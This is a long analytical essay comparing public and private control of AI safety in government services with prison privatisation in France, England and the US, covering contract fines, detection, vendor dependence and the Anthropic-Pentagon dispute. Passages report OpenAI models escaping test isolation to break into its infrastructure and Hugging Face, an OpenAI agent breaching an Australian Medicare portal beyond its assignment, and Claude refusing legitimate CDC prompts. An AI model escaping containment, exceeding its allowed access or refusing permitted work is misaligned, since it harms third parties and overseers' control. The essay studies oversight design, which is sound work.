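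Using a licensed private auditor has a practical attraction, because a private body can pay salaries that a federal agency can't. But this is also the part of the plan that fits worst with the argument from incomplete contracts. A government can specify how many tests an auditor runs, but would find it much harder to specify how thorough the auditor should be. If developers choose and pay their auditors, an auditor can save effort and please its client by being less thorough. A licence lets the state punish this, but only after officials discover it.

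Some current commitments leave more to the companies. On 29 September 2026, six American firms signed a White House accord of voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Earlier that month, Karpf discussed Amodei's first essay in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), asking whether the industry should be "permitted to police and regulate itself" and pointing out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow.

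Governments had a larger part in the declaration that the French presidency published as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* on 9 November 2026. The Dutch government's version, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories. They promise compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, "under the oversight of those authorities", and "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation".

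The developers' specific promises are weaker. They will support evaluation by qualified outsiders "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves open who decides when it is appropriate. They will also build mechanisms to shut down models "within their control", so the companies keep control over shutdown. Stanciuc reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) that the French group CeSIA complained that the call lacks teeth. The wording on outside evaluation supports that complaint.

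All these plans apply to AI developers generally, and would help a benefits office only indirectly, by making the model it buys less likely to be dangerous. For government deployments, the nearest equivalents are the European and American rules that already make agencies responsible for monitoring a system and stopping it when necessary. None of the plans or rules includes the full French division, in which a company runs the system and only public employees may control the live safeguards, though someone may have proposed it elsewhere. Amodei's plan is closer to Chalandon's 1986 bill, since both have outsiders inspect a company that guards itself.

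### When safety is the hardest thing to specify

The argument for buying what can be specified is weaker if safety is the least specifiable part of an AI system. A prison contract can at least define a guard's post and hours, but nobody can list in advance all the ways a model might mislead a caseworker or misuse its access to a database. Some of the danger also originates long before deployment. Amodei writes that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on "how carefully it is trained", and a buyer cannot measure that care. An agency might therefore write an excellent contract for everything except what worries it most. Regulation does not avoid this problem because, as Hart and colleagues point out, any regulatory policy can itself be understood as an incomplete contract.

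Supporters of a public guard can accept all of this and reply that it is why the state should hold the safety functions. If a contract cannot define safe operation, a vendor can save money on safety without breaking the contract, and in the model, the case for public control gets stronger as the harm from such savings grows. The state also does not need a complete definition of danger to guard against it, because an official who controls the connection to an AI model can cut it off on suspicion, as a guard can turn away a lorry.

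This is a good reply for live safeguards but a much weaker one for training, because being able to halt a badly trained model doesn't let a public employee improve its training. The state could take over training only by developing models itself.

The reply also omits the second condition for public provision, that improvements matter little or that public employees have enough reason to make them. Hart and colleagues thought prisons had limited room for improvement, but methods for monitoring AI are young and imperfect. An agency that monitors its system conscientiously with outdated tools could protect claimants less well than a vendor with better ones. When cost-cutting does serious harm and innovation also matters a great deal, the model does not clearly support either public or private provision, as Hart and colleagues concede for schools.

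Their treatment of defence suggests a way to get some of both. They argue that governments should buy weapons from private firms, because buyers can specify how a weapon should perform and private firms have more reason to innovate, but should keep the armed forces public. Much as French prisons buy electronic security equipment for their guards, an agency could buy monitoring software, preferably from a firm other than the model's vendor, and have its own staff decide when to stop the system. The agency would need people who can judge the quality of that software, and it would have to compete with the vendors to hire them.

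## The case for keeping operation and safety in one organisation

Even good people hired by an agency to watch an AI system will not know what the people who run it know. The engineer who installs model updates may remember which version began to misread dates, much as a prison cook probably notices untouched trays before the guards do. If separate organisations handle operation and safety, that knowledge has to pass between them and may arrive late. Staff who share an employer may also agree more easily on priorities, which the French sociologist Fabrice Guilbaud calls shared rationality.

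People draw opposite conclusions from this observation. Some think the state should run the service as well as guard it, while others would give both jobs to a company and hold it accountable for the results.

### Why a jailer might have to be public

In 2004 Israel's parliament authorised a privately run, for-profit prison for 800 inmates near Beersheba. The company's employees would have been allowed to search prisoners, use force on them and order short periods of isolation. In November 2009 the Supreme Court struck the law down by eight votes to one, before the prison held any prisoners.

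Dorit Beinisch, the court's president, reasoned that imprisonment gravely infringes a person's liberty, and that a state can justify this because it acts for the public. When a company with its own financial interest runs the prison, it infringes the prisoner's liberty and dignity beyond the sentence itself. She held that the savings the government hoped for did not justify this. Her argument did not depend on a prediction that the company would treat prisoners worse than the state did. Edmond Levy, the dissenter, thought the court should have waited to see how the prison worked in practice, since it had no evidence yet of how the company would use its power. That evidence matters if the wrong lies in how the company treats prisoners, but a well-run prison would not count against the ruling if the wrong lies in a company holding that power at all.

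The ruling does not fully support the argument for public operation, because Beinisch objected to private coercion and a French firm that cooks and cleans coerces nobody. A defender of delegated management can therefore accept her reasoning, which is close to what the Conseil d'État told the French government in 1986.

The political philosopher Chiara Cordelli goes further in *The Privatized State* (2020). Her objection is to private discretion, and it applies to charities as well as to companies. In outline, the argument goes like this:

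1. Whoever administers a public service makes decisions that no law or contract fully settles.
2. Some of these decisions change what citizens may do, or what they owe and are owed.
3. Such a decision is legitimate only if the person who makes it acts for all citizens, in an office that answers to democratic authority.
4. A contractor's employee does not hold such an office.
5. So contractors should not make these decisions, even if they would make them well.

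Hart and colleagues also start from the first premise, but a more complete contract would reduce the harm they worry about. Cordelli argues that a contractor has no standing to fill the gaps in a contract, even if it does so honestly and wisely.

In the benefits office, a vendor that writes the model's instructions for doubtful claims is making decisions of this kind. Arguably, so is a vendor that installs a slightly stricter version of the model, even if nobody at the company meant it to be stricter. Storing logs and maintaining servers less clearly involve such decisions. The argument therefore covers more than the live safeguards, but it doesn't require the state to own the computers.

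This argument's weakness is that someone can hold a public office without deciding anything. An overloaded caseworker can formally act for the public while the model makes most of the decisions. Cordelli argues for reforming public administration as well as limiting privatisation, so this objection applies less to her than to anyone who thinks it is enough to have public employees in the role.

### What governments run and what they still buy

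Public operation may also keep a government competent. In *The Big Con* (2023), the economists Mariana Mazzucato and Rosie Collington argue that organisations learn by doing, so a government that hands its work to consultants and contractors gradually loses the ability to do it, and with that the ability to judge whether others do it well. This matters more for AI than for prison catering, because a guard doesn't need to know how to cook, but someone who monitors an AI system needs to know how models fail, and running one is a good way to learn that.

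The French state has tried running AI services itself. Its digital directorate, DINUM, built a set of them called Albert on open-weight models, including some from Meta and the French company Mistral. An early version helped advisers at France Services, the state's local help counters, answer questions about administrative procedures. With open weights, a body like DINUM does not depend on a vendor day to day, but it still relies on companies to train the models and make the processors. If the model developers stopped publishing weights, the services would keep working but slowly fall behind.

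Britain's government took on less. Civil servants built Humphrey, a set of tools for tasks such as sorting responses to public consultations, but *The Guardian* reported in 2025 that they relied on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A government in that position still depends on the vendors for updates. In both countries, the state bought or borrowed the part of the system that most determines its behaviour.

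The main objection to the public version is that governments employ too few people who understand these models. American government lawyers came close to conceding this at a hearing on 30 July 2026, in a lawsuit over the Defense Department's treatment of Anthropic. According to Fortune (2026), they argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department cannot evaluate them as it would hardware. The lawyers had an interest in saying so, because they were defending a decision to exclude a supplier. Still, if a department with the Pentagon's budget finds models this hard to assess, a benefits office is unlikely to do better alone.

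The public camp can answer this in part from the record in the same lawsuit. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department and outside cloud providers tested each new version of Anthropic's model, Claude, before approving it for operational use. They gave it prompts that imitated real work and compared its answers with those of people and with a baseline. Anthropic neither ran nor supervised the tests. A public body can evidently learn to run such tests without being able to build a model, though they find only the failures the testers think to look for.

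### Companies that run the whole prison

A good argument for having one private company run the whole prison is that it makes clear who is responsible when something goes wrong. When cardboard reaches a French prison workshop late, the firm running the workshop can blame the guards at the gate, and the guards can blame the firm's supplier. A company that employs both the foreman and the guards has to answer for the delay itself.

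Stephenson's *Private Prison Management Needs Reform* describes and rejects a related argument. The argument is that a government can replace a contractor that performs badly but cannot fire itself, so companies that have to compete for the next contract should take care to avoid scandals.

In an English private prison, the director and the guards all work for the company. Officials combine about thirty indicators, on matters such as security, rehabilitation and prisoners' health, into a score from 1 to 5 for the prison, as Rivet describes. Two public controllers work in each prison. They can decide on curfews and on the temporary release of certain prisoners, but they spend most of their time checking the company's work against the contract. South African controllers have more authority over security. They can order searches and authorise the use of force, so public officials control part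 of what France calls guarding, even in a private prison.

American prison companies have more freedom than French ones. Rivet reports that their own compliance officers check their work and that the companies send the results to the Federal Bureau of Prisons, which gives each company an overall rating. A high rating can earn the company additional credits. According to Stephenson, state laws usually provide for some public monitoring and reserve decisions about release for the state, but they don't cover many other matters, including the use of force, and so leave them to the company. Private prisons held about 9% of state prisoners and 18% of federal ones, according to a 2022 estimate.

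American companies are also less accountable for their results than the theory requires. Governments usually pay them a daily rate per prisoner and choose the lowest bidder. Stephenson found that 65% of contracts guaranteed payment for a set share of the beds, whether or not prisoners filled them. Two companies, CoreCivic and GEO Group, had almost 80% of the market, so a government that dismissed one had few alternatives. Journalists can use freedom-of-information requests to investigate federal prisons, but not private ones.

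Accreditation adds little, because the American Correctional Association mostly checks that a prison has written policies and leaves their content to the company. The association gave a perfect score to the Walnut Grove prison a year after a federal judge called it "a cesspool of unconstitutional and inhuman acts and conditions".

A defender of private prisons could say that these are faults of American contracts, which a better government would not sign. England is a fairer test because its private prisons have resident controllers and face the same independent inspectorate as public ones.

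When the company G4S took over Birmingham prison in 2011, it was the first time a British government had transferred a working public prison to a private operator. In December 2016 prisoners rioted for more than twelve hours across four wings. When Peter Clarke, the chief inspector of prisons, visited in the summer of 2018, he found violence, drugs and filth, and staff who had lost control of much of the building. Within days the justice ministry took charge, sent in a public governor and about 30 extra officers, and cut the number of prisoners by 300. The ministry had planned to stay for six months, but it kept the prison, which formally returned to public management in July 2019. G4S paid £9.9 million towards the cost.

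Supporters of private operation can fairly say that the state dismissed a failing operator and made it pay. Earlier in 2018 Clarke had used the same emergency procedure for Nottingham and Exeter, both publicly run, where the government had no contractor to dismiss. But the state did not take over Birmingham until twenty months after the riot, and it took an inspection to prompt the move, although public controllers had been inside the prison throughout. Clarke blamed inertia both in the company and among the officials who monitored the contract. The rescue also depended on experienced prison officers employed by the state, which it would not have had if companies ran every prison.

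### Safeguards inside the developer

An AI developer made its system, so it has a better claim than a prison company to know that system best. It can also change how a model is trained, which a public guard cannot do. And a vendor with thousands of customers may see a new kind of failure many times before any single agency does.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes safeguards for three stages: research, use by staff and release to customers. A model must pass a review before moving to the next stage. During research, OpenAI keeps models in closed environments. Before and during staff use, it tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend and monitors it closely. After release, the company tries to block misuse as well as misbehaviour by the model itself.

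The research stage has the strictest controls. Training runs without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has connected anyway. Staff can also stop a model's output within 35 seconds, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). That figure applies to research jobs, not to a model in use at a benefits office.

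In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI also argues that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, this would be a *safety case*, a comprehensive argument about the system's risks with evidence for each step, as used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and expects it will be hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because models become complex in new ways as their capabilities grow.

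An outside agency could do very little of this. It could demand and read a safety case, but the evidence would come from experiments that only the developer can run.

The objection is that the developer then judges itself while competing to release the next model. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of company leaders recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees those decisions. Everyone who weighs a delay against its commercial cost therefore belongs to the company that would bear that cost, whereas a British controller, though possibly ineffective, does not work for the prison company.

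Good intentions and close knowledge have also failed in internal testing, the stage where OpenAI has most control. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that during cybersecurity tests, the company's models got round the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of its own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure what they could do, but nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. An outside guard might not have prevented this, but the incident counts against the idea that whoever runs a system can be relied on to contain it.

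OpenAI itself does not defend a purely private version. In the same paper it asks governments to require developers, hosting companies, deployers and users to secure the systems they control, and to strengthen the public institutions that test models before release. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, also names four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, whose staff assess the company's models and safeguards from a secure environment on its premises. The protocols include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest. Like British controllers, the assessors work inside the company, but none of them represents a government.

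The law puts some outside pressure on AI companies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the models that fall under California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's AI Act. But Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), who assessed twelve AI companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria, point out that new laws increasingly use companies' own frameworks to hold them to account. Where a law only requires a company to publish a framework and follow it, the company still chooses how demanding the framework is, a flaw that American prison accreditation shares.

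### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) and one of its vendors fought over which of them should decide what an AI model was safe to do.

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. From March 2025 the defence department used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through Anthropic's partner companies. Anthropic's terms for the department were looser than its commercial ones. They permitted offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, for example, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

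In autumn 2025 the department demanded a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that lawmakers did not foresee when they wrote existing laws. In an email in January 2026, he wrote that the proposed limits came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave" and that Anthropic was not second-guessing the department's expertise in its own operations.

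Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, called these concerns "understandable" when the two sides met on 24 February, but said the department had other vendors who had never raised them and would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. About an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth then barred military contractors from doing business with Anthropic, and in early March he formally designated the company a supply-chain risk, which excluded it from work on national security systems.

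Anthropic had hardly any control over the model in use, though both sides argued as if it did. Its limits existed only in the contract. It could not see the department's prompts, alter a deployed model or shut it down. Claude Gov included a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic had no access to the scores and the monitor could not intervene. The department and its contractors therefore controlled every safeguard that operated while the model was in use.

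Emil Michael, the official whose memo justified the designation, wrote that Anthropic had asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that he was referring to a December 2025 meeting where Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. A private company that approved operations by telephone would have held a live safeguard, but Judge Rita Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage limits.

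A vendor can also restrain a customer through training, which stays in the model after delivery. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency. Nobody had stepped in to block the prompts, but for a while the vendor's idea of safety prevailed over the agency's. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to resolve the problem.

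The courts have disagreed. On 27 August 2026 Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She struck down Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the designation made under one law, but accepted that the department may choose whichever vendor it likes. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld, two to one, a parallel designation made under a different law, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, for the majority, took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

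Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court will probably agree, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

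The department applies the public version of the argument to war. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, Thayer (2026) says in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". This is persuasive on the question of authority. If a private company should not decide when a guard may use force on a prisoner, it is hard to see why one should decide when an army may use force.

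But an organisation with the authority to decide may lack the knowledge to decide well. A lawful use can still be beyond what a model does reliably, and Anthropic knew more than the department about where Claude fails. The department could have treated that knowledge as advice and tested it. It could also have accepted the legitimacy argument without punishing Anthropic for giving the advice.

The dispute shows that a private vendor overseeing its own safety can also face commercial pressure from the government, a source that critics of self-policing tend to overlook. Hegseth could dismiss Anthropic's limits because he had other vendors that did not impose them. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Any vendor thinking of refusing a government customer on safety grounds must now weigh the risk of a loss on that scale.

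## Can the state supervise a contractor it depends on?

Pete Hegseth could drop Anthropic because the Defense Department had other vendors, but the French prison administration has seldom had that option. The same few groups of companies have competed for its service contracts since 1989, and prisoners need meals every day, so officials can hardly ever carry out a threat to dismiss a contractor. To supervise the firms at all, they needed a smaller penalty that they could use. It took them almost twenty years to get one, and a few years later they were limiting it because they feared companies would stop bidding.

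Nathan Rivet's research is the main source for this history. Rivet interviewed officials and company staff, observed daily work in four part-private prisons, one public prison and a regional control office between 2019 and 2023, and compared contracts from 1990, 2001, 2008, 2015 and 2017. This kind of research works well for showing what controllers do and why, but it can't show whether prisoners ate better as a result, which would take measurements from many more prisons.

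### Penalties too large to use

When the first part-private prisons opened in 1990, nobody there had the title of controller. An administrative manager who also ran several other services was responsible for checking the firm's work. One woman who held such a post in the 1990s told Rivet she "had never heard of" contract control. A retired controller with almost thirty years in part-private prisons recalled that firms followed the parts of the contract that suited them. Many clauses were so vague that the two sides could argue indefinitely about what they meant.

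A former official gave Rivet the example of pasta. A contract might specify 310 grams per prisoner, and an inspector would find the firm serving 280. The firm's manager would reply that it hardly mattered, since the prisoners didn't like the pasta and left it. The inspector could threaten to cancel the contract, but it would cover several prisons and be worth millions of euros, and no government would cancel it over 30 grams of pasta.

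France's national audit office, the Cour des comptes, found a similar problem with payments. Its report *Garde et réinsertion*, adopted in January 2006, explains that a prison director could block a firm's payment by refusing to certify that the firm had done the work. Directors almost never did so, probably because the measure seemed too harsh for faults that were usually isolated. A 1991 scheme had sorted faults into three levels of severity, which determined how urgently they had to be repaired. It was so cumbersome that it had failed by 1992, and the administration revised it only for maintenance.

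The auditors called the state's control superficial, and their findings support this. At Villenauxe-la-Grande, Saint-Mihiel and Osny, the posts for staff to check the services were vacant. Directors who mainly wanted their prisons to run smoothly preferred to make deals with the firms. The companies had lawyers and technicians, while the central office that dealt with them had too few people with the right skills. Each firm had to give the state an annual report, but the 1989 contracts included no way to enforce this, and some reports came late or not at all. The same contracts allowed officials to inspect the firms' documents and premises, but officials never did so.

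The auditors quote a passage about housekeeping services from the 1999 report on the northern prisons. The firm had not reported on these services, and the regional office had little to say about them. The report concluded that the firm was still providing them satisfactorily.

The auditors judged the firms' services broadly satisfactory, and in some places the firms did more than their contracts required. In several northern prisons they almost doubled the hours of general practitioners, partly to treat prisoners with AIDS, and most firms paid independent laboratories to test the food. A simple reading of Hart and colleagues' model would instead predict that a contractor skimps wherever the contract allows. The firms may have wanted to win the next contract, and an outbreak of food poisoning would have been hard to hide.

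However, superficial control let officials and firms keep changing the services without amending the contracts, so the administration gradually lost track of what it was buying. Some firms did extra work for free, while others demanded payment. Spending on tasks outside the contracts rose by 145% between 1995 and 2000, from €2.7 million to €6.6 million, and headquarters did not look into it.

### Indicators, fines and people from the industry

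In the mid-2000s the administration began hiring managers from the industry it was trying to supervise. One of them arrived in 2006 after a career entirely in private companies. He told Rivet that his colleagues had been talking about partnership, and that he wanted a client-supplier relationship instead. The client would state what it needed, set a level of service and charge the supplier for falling short.

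The contracts signed from 2008 include more than a hundred performance indicators, each tied to a fine. They cover things such as the temperature and quantity of the food and the number of activities on offer. A controller who found 30 grams of pasta missing could now impose a small fine on the firm without ending the contract.

Controllers used the new power, and the fines rose from less than €1 million in 2010 to more than €5 million in 2013. Over that period, controllers were learning to use the indicators and the number of part-private prisons was growing, so the increase isn't evidence that the services got worse. It also isn't evidence that the fines improved them, because if fines worked perfectly, firms would commit no breaches and the total would be zero.

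The fines were also small compared with the value of the contracts. According to the Cour des comptes, the 2001 contracts cost about €96 million a year before tax, and by 2013 the administration had many more prisons under contract. Fines therefore probably amounted to well under 5% of the companies' revenue on average, though some prisons fined much more heavily than others.

The firms' employees disliked the change. A cook who had worked in prisons for thirty years complained to Rivet of "zero room for maneuver" and constant surveillance. The firms' staff spoke of "penalty markets", and controllers answered that these were "performance markets".

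A fine is of little use unless somebody finds the breach, and the state was slower to improve at finding breaches. According to *Question écrite n° 90205* (Lebreton, 2010), published by the Assemblée nationale, the audit office recommended in 2010 that the firms' services be audited more often, especially in struggling prisons, and by more professional staff. Lebreton asked the ministry how the government would make the staff more professional. The ministry replied in January 2011 that outside specialists had just begun unannounced audits of catering and maintenance at every prison in two groups of contracts. It had also recruited catering experts for its regional offices and drawn up checklists for controllers.

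By October 2021, when officials testified to the Assemblée nationale's *Commission d'enquête sur les dysfonctionnements et manquements de la politique pénitentiaire française* (2021), contract control had three levels. About ten people worked on it in the central office, each region had a unit, and each prison had a small team with technical and administrative skills. The administration had also built its own software to track the contracts. This system had developed from one that relied on part-time managers in 1990.

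### Why the state capped the fines

During the 2010s the administration decided it had gone too far with penalties. The retired controller told Rivet that a single penalty could sometimes wipe out ten years of a firm's margin on the work. A former national manager said a company would hesitate to bid if it expected to lose 5 or 6% of its income to fines throughout a four-year contract. A firm with a 5% profit margin would then make no profit. The administration therefore capped penalties, partly so that companies would keep bidding.

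The prison administration already knew how few bidders it had. According to the Cour des comptes, all the bids it opened in April 2000 for the second generation of contracts came from companies that held first-generation contracts. The finance ministry's inspectors criticised the lack of competition and recommended restarting the tender. The justice minister agreed, against the prison administration's advice, with eight months left on the existing contracts. To keep the prisons running in the meantime, the administration had to extend those contracts.

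The second attempt, in 2001, redistributed the regions among the same firms, Gepsa, Idex and Siges (which belonged to Sodexho). Their prices were 3.9% lower than in the old contracts and 9.6% lower than in the abandoned round. Even a few familiar bidders will compete if the client shows it is prepared to start again. But the auditors could not tell whether the firms had accepted smaller profits or planned to provide a worse service.

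The state had made the market hard to enter. Each long contract combined eight functions across a large region, and the selection criteria favoured companies with experience of prisons. One company, Dalkia, withdrew from the first round because every suitable partner was already working with a competitor. Newcomers also needed information that the administration didn't have, such as what proportion of prisoners bought goods from the prison shop. The administration had neglected contract control for ten years, so it could not properly describe the job to firms that weren't already doing it.

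Splitting the contracts by function might not have helped much, since the same companies were leading suppliers of catering and maintenance outside prisons. Publicly run prisons that wanted help with repairs or workshops often hired these companies too.

Changing contractors also cost the state money. Some outgoing firms had installed equipment, such as generators, and could not agree with their successors on a price for it, so the state bought the disputed items for nearly €3 million.

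In *À la recherche de la concurrence* (2023), Rivet argues that the state built this market with the companies to keep them in it and secure a minimum of competition. Rivet's doctoral thesis summary describes the public sector as both the captive and the architect of the market. The evidence about motives is largely what officials told Rivet, but the tender of 2000 makes their fear of losing bidders easy to believe. It is less clear that the cap attracted new companies, as the three that led the market in 2001 are still its historical leaders.

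At the 2021 hearing, the committee's chairman asked what pressure officials could put on firms over delays and poor work. The two who answered talked about having one contractor on site, more reliable contracts and minimum levels of performance, but neither mentioned fines.

### A fine for tagliatelle and a waiver for repairs

The same kind of contract can be enforced strictly in one prison and leniently in another, because controllers decide what to do about each breach. In one prison that Rivet studied, controllers fined the firm €750 for disrupting the menu by serving tagliatelle instead of pasta twists. One of them said, laughing, that her job was to make "her provider suffer". A controller elsewhere counted every broken neon light before calculating the penalty.

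Other controllers avoid fines where they can. One disliked even the word "penalty" because it sounded like a punishment, and proposed "non-performance" instead. Another compared the state and the firm to a couple who must both make concessions or divorce.

In one prison, many cells in one of the buildings were unusable, so prisoners were overcrowded. The controllers let the firm postpone painting, fixing leaks and changing light bulbs in another building so that its workers could repair the cells. The controllers could have punished each postponed repair as a breach of contract. Waiving the penalties served the prisoners better, because enforcing them would have given the firm a financial reason to change light bulbs while prisoners slept in overcrowded cells.

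Because controllers have discretion, the outcome also depends on who the controller is. One controller, who came from "a family of civil servants" and had spent their whole career in public service, opposed public-private partnerships on principle and had no qualms about imposing heavy fines. Younger colleagues tended to treat contract control as a skill that would help their careers. Firms that do equally good work may therefore pay very different fines. One official also worried that staff in certain prisons treated the contractor's employees "as slaves".

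Leniency towards a firm makes guards suspicious. When one controller explained a firm's difficulties to the guards, they accused him of covering up for it. He may have been right about the difficulties, but in the 1990s prison directors also made private arrangements with firms, which auditors later found almost impossible to reconstruct. It is much easier to tell good judgement from favouritism if the controller records each waiver, the reason for it and what the firm did in return.

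### How large a fine has to be

Suppose a benefits office hires a vendor to run an AI model that drafts decisions on claims. The contract requires the vendor to run a monthly safety check, and each skipped check saves the vendor €4,000. The office discovers 20% of skipped checks.

A vendor that cares only about money will run the check when *p* × *F* is greater than *S*, where *S* is the saving from skipping it, *p* the probability of detection and *F* the fine. Here the fine must exceed €4,000 ÷ 0.2, or €20,000. That is also what a vendor that skips every check will have saved by the time the office catches it, which happens in the fifth month on average.

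If the contract caps the fine at €10,000, skipping a check costs the vendor an average of €2,000 in fines and saves it €4,000. The vendor therefore gains €2,000 a month, or €24,000 a year. The office may collect several fines and believe its supervision is working, but it would have to detect more than 40% of skipped checks to deter the vendor with a capped fine.

| Detection | Fine | Share of fines waived | Average fine per skipped check | Vendor's average gain from skipping |
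|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | €10,000 | None | €2,000 | €2,000 |
| 20% | €25,000 | None | €5,000 | −€1,000 |
| 40% | €10,000 | None | €4,000 | €0 |
| 50% | €10,000 | None | €5,000 | −€1,000 |
| 50% | €10,000 | Half | €2,500 | €1,500 |

In the last row, the office waives half its fines. The vendor then gains from skipping checks even at a detection rate of 50%, and the office would have to catch more than 80% of skipped checks to make skipping unprofitable. This assumes the vendor does nothing in return for the waiver. The French firm that postponed its painting had to repair cells instead, so it saved little or no work.

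The example leaves out the vendor's hope of a new contract. Suppose renewal would bring it €200,000 in profit, and each detected breach raises the chance of losing the renewal by ten percentage points. Being caught then costs the vendor an average of €20,000 on top of the capped fine, and the €30,000 total is enough to deter it even at 20% detection. But if the office has no other vendor to turn to, a detected breach doesn't affect the chance of renewal, and the vendor risks only the €10,000 fine. Dependence on a single supplier can therefore weaken deterrence even if the contract stays the same.

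The calculation also makes sense of the French administration's changes in the 2010s, when it capped the fines but gave controllers one or two technicians to help them and introduced its own monitoring software. Smaller fines are easier for firms to bear, and they deter as well as large ones if controllers detect enough additional breaches. It is uncertain whether detection in French prisons rose that much.

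A fine that exceeds what the vendor saves by skipping a check may still be far smaller than the harm. If a skipped check does €30,000 of damage to claimants on average and the office detects 20% of skipped checks, the fine would have to be €150,000 for the vendor's expected penalty to equal the damage. Few companies would sign such a contract. For breaches that could do serious harm, the office is better off with a safeguard that works in real time, such as a rule in its own software that holds back every draft until the check has run.

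### Supervising an AI vendor

French prison officials depended on their contractor partly because they bought eight services in one package. They preferred a package because a prison director has only one manager to call, the contractor coordinates the other companies, and headquarters has fewer tenders to run. A benefits office will find a package attractive for similar reasons if one company offers the model, the application, log storage and monitoring together. But many companies could supply one of these parts and far fewer could supply them all, which is another reason to buy the monitoring from a separate firm.

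The cost of leaving matters as much as the number of suppliers. If switching vendors would cost the office €300,000, switching saves money only once poor service costs it more than that, and the present vendor can let the service deteriorate until then. The cost of switching includes moving records, retraining caseworkers and reworking instructions that engineers have tailored to one model. The office can reduce it by keeping its own copies of the instructions, test cases and past results. These would also give it the kind of information that newcomers to the French market lacked, such as how many claims arrive, how many are unusual and what a typical one costs to process.

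Long contracts make the problem worse. Officials at the hearing of the Assemblée nationale said that under France's public-private partnerships even installing a telephone line can take a long time, though firms respond much faster when the work affects security. An AI vendor would replace its models many times over the thirty years of such a contract, so an office should be able to renegotiate or leave far sooner.

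Access to logs may be the cheapest improvement, because it raises the rate of detection. By the time a controller reaches a prison kitchen, the prisoners may have eaten the food that needed inspecting, but a computer can record every check that an AI vendor runs. If the office receives complete logs and reads them, it will discover nearly every skipped check, and a fine of a little over €4,000, well below the cap, will be enough to deter the vendor from skipping them.

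The logs have to be reliable, though. A vendor that keeps them can omit entries, so the office has good reason to run the logging application itself. A log may also record that a check ran but not whether anyone looked at the result.

Testing a vendor's model requires staff. A benefits office that asks its IT manager to supervise the vendor is roughly where French prisons were in 1990. But the office doesn't need its own laboratory. A central team could test the models that many agencies use, as the French central office oversees contracts for the whole country, while one or two people in each agency check how the model handles local cases. France's unannounced audits suggest keeping the test dates secret as well as the test cases.

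### The Medicare portal breach

A government with good logs and testers may still depend on a company to report its own failures. In September 2026, Australia learned from OpenAI that one of the company's agents had broken into a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, in June (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

Australia had not hired OpenAI to run the portal. The agent was an internal one, without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and was assigned to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament. In the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then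 found a way into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service without a password and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records or personal information.

OpenAI recorded the incident internally by 12 August, up to 54 days after it happened, following a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It then waited 29 days before writing to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Its email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff noticed it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

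Only OpenAI had records of what its agent had done, and Services Australia apparently did not notice the intrusion on its own systems. If the company had kept quiet, the government might never have found out. To its credit, OpenAI reported the breach, and it later apologised for its slow response. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

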